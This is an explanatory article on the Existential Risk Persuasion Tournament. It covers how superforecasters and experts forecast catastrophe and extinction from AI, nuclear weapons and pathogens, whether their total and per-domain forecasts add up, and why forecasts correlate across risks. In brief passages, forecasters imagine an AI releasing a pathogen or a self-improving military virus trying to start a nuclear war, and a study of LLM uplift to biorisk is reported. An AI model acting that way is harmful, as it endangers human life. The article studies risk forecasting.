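# How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared total and per-domain catastrophe forecasts

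## What the tournament asked and what each group forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting competition about the largest dangers facing humanity, from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events were to kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and how likely they were to kill nearly everyone. It asked separately about the total risk from any cause, so each group's total can be compared with its forecasts for individual causes.

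Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters: people with a record of very accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The other 80 were experts of various kinds. A "domain expert" is one of those experts forecasting on their own field, such as an AI expert on AI risk. (Some of the institute's posts give the two group sizes the wrong way round. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80 of them.)

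The results came out in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

### Four rounds of forecasting

In a typical forecasting tournament, many people forecast near-future events, and the organizers score them to learn whose forecasts to trust. A few months before the XPT began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that this format suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT was an attempt at a different format that paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

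Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, where they could revise their forecasts after some discussion. In the third stage, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the combined team debated the questions again before its members submitted new individual forecasts. Finally, the teams saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could update once more. Teams also wrote up the best case for their median forecast and the cases for higher and lower ones. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

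### How to pay for a forecast about 2100

For questions that resolved in 2024 or 2030, the institute could promise prizes for accuracy and wait. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. A forecaster who reports probability $p$ pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real belief is $q$, the expected penalty is

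$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Honesty pays.

But the rule works only once the outcome is known. For a question about 2100, that is 78 years away, too late to motivate anyone, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to receive a reward.

Reciprocal scoring gets around this by scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, which are available now, rather than the outcome. If those other people are careful and well informed, a good prediction of their forecasts should be close to a good prediction of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

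In the XPT, participants gave their own probability for each long-run question and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, explains that participants were scored on those predictions. They therefore earned money for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, a skill the institute calls intersubjective accuracy, and their own probabilities for 2100 did not directly affect what they earned.

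Superforecasters had more of it than experts, and in both groups the people who had more of it gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, far below the medians for everyone. It is tempting to take this as a sign that the low forecasts are the good ones. Hadshar gives a reason to hold back. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know their friends. (The top fifth of domain experts on AI was also only five people.)

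### What counted as a catastrophe

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction included near-extinction. For the AI question, forecasters gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. With a world population of about eight billion, that would require the death of more than 99.9999% of people. One team pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone may number about ten thousand, so a disaster that missed them would not count as extinction.

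For nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute chose to ask about incidents involving nuclear weapons rather than "nuclear war", so a terrorist bomb or a launch in response to a false alarm would count. The question excluded reactor accidents, dirty bombs, weapons tests and accidental detonations. The non-anthropogenic question covered causes that humans don't bring about, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but excluded natural pathogens. The institute asked about the total separately rather than computing it from the other answers.

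The institute's funders worried about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm, such as a team's written account of the most convincing route to a lethal pandemic. So participants forecast catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. In the main tournament, they forecast a milder event, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humans within five years. For engineered pathogens, the median forecasts for 2100 were 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among domain experts. For natural pathogens, they were about 3.6% and 8.14%.

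Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that in their written reasoning on that milder question, teams most often put the historical rate of such natural pandemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. That rate implies a roughly 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups forecast a much lower chance, mostly because they thought modern medicine had made the historical record a poor guide.

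### The forecasts

These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the number of forecasters in brackets where the institute's posts give it.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% (88) | 12% (30) | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% (88) | 8% (13) | 0.074% (88) | 0.55% (13) |
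| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% (73) | 3% (7) | 0.01% (73) | 1% (7) |
| Natural pathogens | 1% (73) | 0.85% (7) | 0.0018% (73) | 0.01% (7) |
| All pathogens (sum of the two rows above) | 1.8% | 3.85% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause (separate question) | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Williams gives the number of superforecasters in the final pathogen survey as 73 in one place and 77 in another. The experts' 0.09% for non-anthropogenic catastrophe deserves less trust than the rest of the table because it comes from a personal blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), which also gives the experts' total as 28.95%, while the institute gives 20%. The institute's posts give no matching expert figure for extinction.

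The expert columns also combine forecasts from different groups. Thirty AI experts produced the 12%, thirteen nuclear experts the 8%, and seven biorisk experts the pathogen figures. This matters for any attempt to add up the columns. The superforecasters' total for catastrophe is slightly above the sum of their per-domain forecasts, while the experts' total is slightly below theirs.

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters on almost every question, and the ratio between the two groups' forecasts was larger for extinction than for catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, the experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction. The ratio rose from under six to about eight for AI, and from 2.2 to 6 for total risk. The institute describes AI as the topic where the groups were furthest apart, which is true in percentage points.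 The largest ratio was for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was a hundred times the superforecasters', though that expert median comes from only seven people.

Superforecasters also ranked the risks differently for the two outcomes. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Domain experts put AI first for both. As a rough comparison, dividing the superforecasters' median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives about one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in six for AI, though no individual necessarily believed these ratios. Superforecasters apparently saw nuclear war as a disaster that most of humanity would survive. Their teams noted that a war between great powers would fall mainly on the Northern Hemisphere and spare remote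 islands and the Arctic. For nuclear experts, the nuclear ratio is about one in 15. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the long cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

Very small forecasts such as 0.0043% may depend partly on the format in which people answer. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. After a reader of the institute's announcement pointed this out, an employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the differences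 in the table.

### Few people changed their minds

Although the tournament paid for persuasion, the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. AI extinction by 2100 was one of the questions that divided participants most at the start, and they disagreed about it nearly as much at the end.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the 2023 report, that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long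 run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high others' long-run AI forecasts would be.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then usually waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. That person had a dozen or so teammates, mostly anonymous. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Several mentioned the effect of dropouts. None of this rules out the psychological explanation, but it suggests that the XPT was a weak test of whether discussion can bring such groups closer to agreement.

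Oddly, forecasts changed on the one topic that participants had no chance to debate. Between the first and last surveys, Williams reports, both groups cut their forecasts of extinction from natural pathogens by an order of magnitude. Superforecasters did the same for engineered pathogens, while the experts' forecast rose slightly, so the gap between the groups on that risk grew. Dropout does not explain these shifts, since they also appear among people who completed both surveys.

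### Who the experts were

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and had either earned the label in earlier research or finished near the top of its later tournaments. The institute found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts then sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 14 people they classed as biorisk experts, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Across the whole tournament, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

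About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which concern about existential risk is common. People who already feared these risks may have been more likely to sign up as experts, in which case the experts' forecasts would reflect who volunteered more than what the field knows. When a reader raised this concern, Williams and colleagues largely agreed. They expected their biorisk experts to be more worried than, say, attendees of a global health security conference, and they edited the post to say that the sample was not representative.

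Selection probably explains some of the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain every forecast. The nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction is more than five times the 0.1% that Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, gave in *The Precipice* for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a broader outcome than extinction. If the experts were repeating the movement's views, their figure should have been lower.

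Early results do not settle which group to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI catastrophe, though forecasting how fast AI improves is very different from forecasting whether it kills people.

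The 2023 report also went through public review at The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research papers, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The evaluators wanted more statistical metrics and more formal inference. After the journal version appeared in 2025, The Unjournal had the language model Claude compare it with the earlier paper. Claude judged that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the new version left out several of their larger suggestions, including the extra statistics. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude could be wrong about this, or that the changes might not have been warranted, and invited the authors to respond.

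## Whether the total risk matched the sum of the separate risks

Suppose a forecaster gives nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2% chance. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them must be at least 4%, because a nuclear catastrophe is enough on its own. It can be at most 6%, which is the answer if the two never happen together. The same limits hold for a longer list of causes $A_1, \dots, A_n$:

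$$\max_i P(A_i) \;\le\; P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \;\le\; \sum_i P(A_i).$$

If the causes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that at least one happens is $1 - \prod_i (1 - P(A_i))$, or 5.92% in the example.

The upper limit applies to a total forecast only if the list of causes is complete. The tournament's total covered any cause at all, so it has room for things that appear in no domain forecast. In general,

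$$\text{total} = \text{sum of the parts} - \text{overlap} + \text{unlisted causes}.$$

Overlap is the probability that the sum counts more than once, either because two listed disasters both happen or because one disaster has two listed causes. Unlisted causes contribute the probability that the outcome happens without any listed cause. Neither quantity can be negative. A forecaster whose total is lower than their own AI forecast has broken the rules of probability. A total higher than the sum is consistent only if the forecaster believes that unlisted causes add at least the difference.

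### The superforecasters' gap

These sums use the superforecasters' medians from Hadshar, who gives pathogen forecasts only for 2100.

| Superforecasters' medians | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI + nuclear + non-anthropogenic | 0.51% | 2.58% | 6.18% |
| Catastrophe: the same with pathogens | – | – | 7.98% |
| Catastrophe: total forecast | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction: AI + nuclear + non-anthropogenic | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.458% |
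| Extinction: the same with pathogens | – | – | 0.470% |
| Extinction: total forecast | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

For catastrophe, the separate forecasts match the total well. They add up to about 8.0% by 2100, or 7.8% if the risks are independent, compared with a total forecast of 9.05%. The difference leaves about one percentage point for all other causes, which is reasonable.

The extinction forecasts fit much worse. The superforecasters' separate risks add up to 0.47% by 2100, but their total is 1%. Treating the risks as independent instead of simply adding them makes no visible difference at such low probabilities. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that superforecasters thought humanity was more likely to die out from something not on the list than from AI, the largest risk on it.

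For 2050, the superforecasters' extinction forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes sum to about 0.04%, but their total forecast is 0.3%. Pathogens can't account for the difference, because superforecasters gave them only 0.012% for the whole period to 2100, which includes any extinction by 2050. Adding all of that 0.012% still leaves about 0.25%, eight times the forecast for AI. The 2030 total also exceeds the sum of the separate forecasts, but pathogens, which have no forecast for that date, could in principle account for the whole difference.

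Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are a useful comparison because they come from one person. As Hadshar lists them, his figures for the tournament's causes add up to about 13.4%, and his total for existential catastrophe is about 16.7%, which leaves roughly a fifth of the total for all other causes. The superforecasters' medians imply that other causes make up more than half of the total risk for 2100 and more than four fifths for 2050.

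The Forecasting Research Institute left climate change out of the separate risks because its damage would come too slowly to kill 10% of people within five years, and because climate experts in pilot interviews thought extinction from it extremely unlikely. The institute says it left out reactor accidents and dirty bombs because its experts did not see them as plausibly catastrophic. The remaining possible sources of additional risk are conventional war, technologies nobody has invented yet, and combinations of disasters. For example, a war that kills 6% of humanity and a pandemic that kills another 5% in the same five years would together pass the 10% mark, though neither would do so alone. These possibilities could easily add a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, but it is much harder to believe that a typical superforecaster thought them eight times as likely as AI to end humanity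 by 2050.

Chance in who took part does not explain much either. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median forecast of total extinction risk by 2100 was fairly narrow, with an upper end about twice the lower end.

### The experts' gap runs both ways

Domain experts put the total risk of catastrophe at 20%, which is lower than the sum of their forecasts for AI (12%), nuclear weapons (8%) and pathogens. That sum is 23.85%, though the combined risk is about 22% if the causes are independent. For extinction, the experts' total of 6% is higher than the sum for the same three causes, which is about 4.6%.

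Overlap between the separate risks could explain the catastrophe figures. In the written arguments that Hadshar summarises, teams named pathogens and nuclear weapons as ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Several forecasters mentioned an AI creating or releasing a "super pathogen". Others worried about armed forces adopting AI for strategic planning without understanding it. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war, and then tries to start one. That catastrophe would fall under both AI and nuclear weapons, so it would be included in the sum twice. If AI caused about a third of the nuclear and pathogen catastrophes that experts had in mind, counting those only once would lower the experts' sum to 20%.

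The same argument makes the superforecasters' figures harder to explain. Their total already exceeds the sum of their separate forecasts, so if those forecasts count some of the same risk twice, unlisted causes have to account for an even larger difference.

But a more mundane explanation for the experts' mismatch is that different sets of experts forecast the total and the separate risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the experts' total covers all the experts in the project, while the forecasts for each risk come only from specialists in that field. A climate expert's view of AI therefore affects the total but none of the separate forecasts.

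The nuclear forecasts show how much the mix of experts can matter. The median forecast for catastrophe was 8% among both nuclear experts and experts from other fields, and 7.24% among people who study existential risk in general. For extinction, the medians were 0.55%, 0.19% and 0.7%, respectively. If experts from other fields were also less worried about AI than AI experts were, the total would be lower than the sum even if each person's answers added up. The experts' columns are therefore close to useless for testing whether the forecasts were coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability.

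### Medians need not add up

The superforecasters' columns have less of this problem, if any, because nearly the same people answered every question. But their figures, like the others, are medians, and medians can fail to add up even when every forecaster's answers are coherent.

The median forecasts for separate risks can add up to less than the median total even when each forecaster's own numbers are coherent. For example, one forecaster might give AI a 6% chance of causing extinction and every other risk 0%, while a second gives 6% only to nuclear weapons and a third gives 6% only to pathogens. Each forecaster's total is 6%, so the median total is 6%, but the median for each of the three risks is zero. The gap arises because the forecasters disagree about which risk to worry about, though someone who saw only the medians might conclude that the group was worried about a fourth risk.

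The sum of the medians can also be higher than any forecaster's total. Suppose three forecasters each give 6% to a different pair of the three risks and 0% to the remaining one. Each risk then has a median of 6%, so the medians sum to 18%, but no forecaster's total is above 12%.

Both examples work because the median forecaster changes from one risk to the next. The effect vanishes if the forecasters rank in the same order on every risk. For example, if one forecaster gives each of the three risks 0%, another gives each 1%, and the third gives each 10%, the median forecaster is always the one who said 1%. Ignoring overlap, that person's total is 3%, which is both the median total and the sum of the medians. In the tournament, people who were high on one risk tended to be high on the others, so the real effect should be much weaker than in the example with zeros.

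### What happens with means

Replacing medians with means tests whether medians caused the gap. If each forecaster's total equals the sum of their forecasts for the separate risks, the mean total equals the sum of the mean forecasts for those risks, however much forecasters disagree about which risk is the most serious. The gap should therefore close if medians caused it.

The individual forecasts are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a package of anonymised data and code from the tournament. A forecaster's probability $p$ of extinction from 2023 to 2100 corresponds to a constant annual risk of

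$$r = 1 - (1-p)^{1/78}.$$

The table gives averages of that annual risk for superforecasters and experts together, excluding forecasts of exactly zero. The geometric mean averages forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so extreme forecasts affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean.

| Annual extinction risk | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.0055% | 0.120% |
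| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 0.021% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.00006% | 0.00005% | 0.008% |
| Sum of the three | 0.0142% | 0.0065% | 0.149% |
| Total forecast | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 0.165% |
| Sum as a share of the total | 50% | 48% | 90% |

With medians, the three named parts account for half of the total. With means, they account for about 90%.

Pathogens, which are missing from the table, could plausibly account for the remaining 10% of the mean total. That 10% is a little over one percentage point by 2100, close to the biorisk experts' median for pathogens. Superforecasters gave pathogens a much lower probability, but in every row of the table the mean is many times the median, so a few high forecasts could raise the mean for pathogens enough to make up the difference.

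Leaving out the forecasts of zero makes little difference to the means. Zeros were more common among the forecasts for separate risks than among those for total risk, so omitting them slightly inflates the separate risks relative to the total. Including them lowers the 90% figure to about 89%.

The effect of high forecasts on the means matters much more. Converted back to probabilities by 2100, the highest forecast of total extinction was about 96% and the highest for AI about 92%. The top 5% of forecasters account for at least a quarter of the mean total. In the non-anthropogenic row, a single forecast of about 50% accounts for about 70% of the mean. So the 90% mostly reflects the most worried participants, whose separate risks seem to add up to their totals reasonably well. Someone in the middle of the group could have given a total of 1% and separate risks adding up to 0.3% without visibly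 changing any of the means, so the 90% is little evidence of how well such participants' forecasts added up.

Disagreement about which risk is most serious probably explains much of the gap in the pooled medians. It is less clear whether it also explains the superforecasters' 2050 figures, because the table covers only 2100 and combines the two groups. In those 2050 figures, the total is more than five times the largest possible sum of the separate risks.

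### Zeros, round numbers and careless answers

The simplest explanation for a mismatch is that people didn't check whether their forecasts added up, and the forecasts contain some signs of this. Seven of 163 people gave AI exactly zero chance of causing extinction by 2100, as did ten of 161 for nuclear weapons and nine of 159 for non-anthropogenic causes. Five of 157, all superforecasters, gave zero for extinction from any cause. Most of the others who answered zero were also superforecasters.

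Taken literally, a probability of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is an odd position to take about asteroids. Most of these forecasters probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, though some may have meant zero literally. One participant remembered a teammate who held that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The 50% forecast for non-anthropogenic extinction is at least as odd. It seems to express uncertainty rather than a belief that asteroids and volcanoes have an even chance of killing everyone this century.

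The answers in between were also extremely spread out. For AI extinction, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the one at the 5th, even without the zeros. For nuclear weapons, the ratio was about 5,800. At the 5th percentile, the order of the two risks was reversed, with the forecast for nuclear weapons more than seven times the one for AI.

Few people have any practice with numbers this small. Karger told Rodriguez that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A forecaster may carefully work out 0.07% for nuclear weapons, then write 1% for the total because people write 1% when they mean "small". Participants also had dozens of questions to answer, and one recalled finding it tedious to reword the same general scepticism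 for each new question about extinction. Someone who changed their AI forecast after a debate might never have gone back to adjust the total.

Rounding up would produce roughly the pattern in the superforecasters' medians, where the ratio of the total to the sum grows as the probabilities shrink. Their total is 1.1 times the sum for catastrophe by 2100, 2.1 times for extinction by 2100, and more than five times for extinction by 2050. The median effect could produce the same pattern if people disagree more widely about smaller risks.

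### The same problem within biorisk

The institute noticed a similar mismatch within the pathogen questions. Domain experts were much more worried than superforecasters about pathogens overall, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific causes of disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a biological weapon attack.

Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall forecast with their forecasts for the separate pathways, or that the experts may have had in mind pathways the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. The questions on biological weapons covered attacks by states and by non-state actors, defined as individuals, groups or organisations without official ties to a government. A forecaster could reasonably have decided that an AI acting by itself was none of these.

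The questions also differed in scale. The weapons questions covered attacks that kill more than 1,000 or more than 100,000 people, and the laboratory question covered leaks that kill at least 1,000. The main tournament's overall question used a threshold of 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people. Two forecasters can agree on how often someone will use a biological weapon and still disagree widely about how bad the worst attack could be. If the experts disagreed in this way, their answers would be coherent. Some forecasters may well have failed to connect the questions, as Williams suggests, but similar answers about the smaller events are weak evidence of this.

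### Nobody seems to have checked individuals

To see which forecasters were coherent, a researcher would have to compare each person's total with the same person's forecasts for the separate risks. No one appears to have published this comparison for the tournament, though the follow-up study on AI ran a coherence check on its own participants. The public data allow the comparison because they give every forecaster an anonymous ID and record the stage of each forecast. A researcher could compare forecasts from the same stage to avoid mistaking an outdated total for an incoherent one.

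The most useful test would compare each person's total with their own AI and nuclear forecasts, without needing the pathogen forecasts. A total below either one is an error no matter what else the person believes. A total several times the sum of their separate forecasts is not an error by itself, but it would show which people to ask about other risks that worried them.

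## Why forecasters who were high on one risk were high on others

Participants who gave higher forecasts for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the forecasts "highly correlated across topics". However, its announcement of the results includes no correlation coefficients and doesn't separate superforecasters from experts here.

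The correlation means that forecasters who gave higher probabilities for one risk tended to give higher probabilities for others. It doesn't show whether the disasters themselves are linked, such as whether an AI catastrophe would make a nuclear one more likely.

### Correlated forecasts, independent events

Suppose Ann thinks AI and nuclear weapons each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Ben thinks each has a 1% chance. Both think the two events are independent, so if Ann learned that an AI catastrophe was certain, her nuclear forecast would stay at 10%. But across the two forecasters, AI and nuclear forecasts are perfectly correlated, because Ann's are higher than Ben's for both risks.

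Forecasts of two risks can also be negatively correlated across forecasters who each think the risks are linked. Suppose Cara gives AI 10% and nuclear weapons 1%, while Dan gives AI 1% and nuclear weapons 10%. Each believes that the less likely disaster could happen only as a result of the other. Both therefore put the chance of both disasters happening at 1%, ten times what it would be if the events were independent.

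Correlated forecasts should affect a reader's view of the events in one way, by making one disaster evidence about the chance of another. Suppose Ann gives AI and nuclear catastrophes a 10% chance each, Ben gives them 1% each, and both treat the two as independent. A reader who thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right would forecast 5.5% for each disaster and about 0.5% for both, the average of Ann's 1% and Ben's 0.01%. If an AI catastrophe happened, the reader's nuclear forecast should rise to about 9%, because the catastrophe would be evidence that Ann was right. The correlation barely changes the chance of at least one disaster, which is 10.5%, compared with 10.7% under independence.

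You can only learn whether a forecaster thinks two events are dependent by asking for a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of one event assuming that the other happens. The tournament didn't ask for any about AI extinction, but Hadshar reports some from a later survey. When forecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the domain experts. But both events are steps in the same AI scenario, so these answers don't show how an AI disaster would change the risk from nuclear weapons or pathogens.

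### How AI changes forecasts of epidemics

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), provides better evidence on dependence. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants forecast the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then forecast it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

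The median expert's starting forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safety rules, and the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought that AI and epidemics were linked, but that policy could remove most of the link.

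These figures put a limit on how likely the experts could have thought the virology result was. The overall risk must be at least the chance of the AI result multiplied by the risk given that result:

$$P(\text{epidemic}) \ge P(\text{AI result}) \times P(\text{epidemic} \mid \text{AI result}).$$

Someone who answers 0.3% and 1.5% can therefore give the AI result at most a 20% chance. That fits the experts' expectations, since most of them thought the result would come after 2030. But OpenAI's model o3 matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who gave those two answers should have raised the 0.3% most of the way to 1.5% after learning of the result.

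It isn't clear that o3's result changed people's forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked about a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The samples were different, and some participants may not have known about o3. Still, people who imagine a test result in advance may overestimate how much it would change their minds.

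Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. About 5.2% of the group with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median forecast fell to 0.2%, and the forecasters said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without.

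Forecasters do connect AI with epidemics, at least for outbreaks thousands of times smaller than the tournament's catastrophes. But the connection is small compared with how much they disagree. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the forecast at the 75th percentile was 200 times the one at the 25th. Supposing that AI matched the virologists raised the median expert's forecast only fivefold.

### Shared causes and fragile worlds

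A shared cause could produce both correlated forecasts and dependent events. Suppose two people agree that a war between great powers would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 10%, and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by the same amount. One gives war a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%. The first person's forecast for each disaster is 4.6% and the second's is 1.9%, so their forecasts are correlated only because they disagree about war. Both people also think the disasters are dependent. For the first person, an AI catastrophe would raise the nuclear forecast from 4.6% to almost 9%, because it would be evidence that war had broken out.

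Weak institutions or AI could play the same role as war in this example. As Karger told Rodriguez, someone who expects AI to be the main technological change of the coming years, and thinks it will worsen biological and nuclear risks, will give high forecasts for all of them because of a single belief.

Karger also thinks the correlation reflects a general view of how fragile or resilient the world is. Two people can read the same history of the Cold War and disagree about how close it came to nuclear disaster. The one who thinks it came very close will probably also doubt that governments can contain an engineered virus or a dangerous AI. Karger considers it impossible to separate excessive optimism or pessimism from a belief that the risks really are linked. The correlation alone can't separate them, but conditional questions could to some extent, because a person who is merely pessimistic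 has no reason to change their nuclear forecast much when told to assume an AI disaster.

According to Karger, experts put extinction from non-anthropogenic causes at 0.004%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. This counts against the idea that experts simply gave larger numbers to everything. But asteroid strikes, one of those causes, have a long public record. A person's general outlook could still strongly affect their forecasts of risks with no such record, including AI and engineered pathogens.

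### Who took part

Recruiting both experts and superforecasters could also produce some of the correlation. Experts had higher medians than superforecasters for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If an analyst pools the two groups, forecasts for these risks will tend to rise together even if they are uncorrelated within each group.

Experts were also much more likely to have ties to effective altruism, where people often learn about these risks together. Karger remembers an expert who based forecasts on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Copying Ord would make someone's forecasts high for AI and engineered pathogens but not for nuclear weapons, where Ord's 0.1% is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%.

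Some people who declined to join the tournament would probably have made the correlation stronger. Three superforecasters told Karger that they declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't serious. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts also declined, because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. These superforecasters would probably have given low forecasts for every risk, and these experts high ones.

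### What people mean by a small number

Forecasts of different risks can also be correlated because people use small numbers differently. One person writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" and another writes 0.001%. If both do this for every risk, the first person's forecast will always be higher, even though they hold the same opinion about each risk.

A simple model shows why the correlation can't separate this habit from a real view about the world. Let $p_{ij}$ be person $i$'s forecast for risk $j$, and write

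$$\log_{10} p_{ij} = r_j + w_i + s_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the general level of forecasts for that risk, $w_i$ is how fragile the person thinks the world is, $s_i$ is their habit with small numbers, and $e_{ij}$ is their opinion about that particular risk. If $w$, $s$ and $e$ vary independently across people, and opinions vary equally widely for each risk, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecasts for any two risks is

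$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w) + \operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(w) + \operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

Worldview and habit affect the correlation between forecasts of different risks only through their sum. If that sum has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude across forecasters, and opinions about specific risks have a standard deviation of half that, the correlation is 0.8. It would be the same whether the shared variation came entirely from worldview or entirely from habit.

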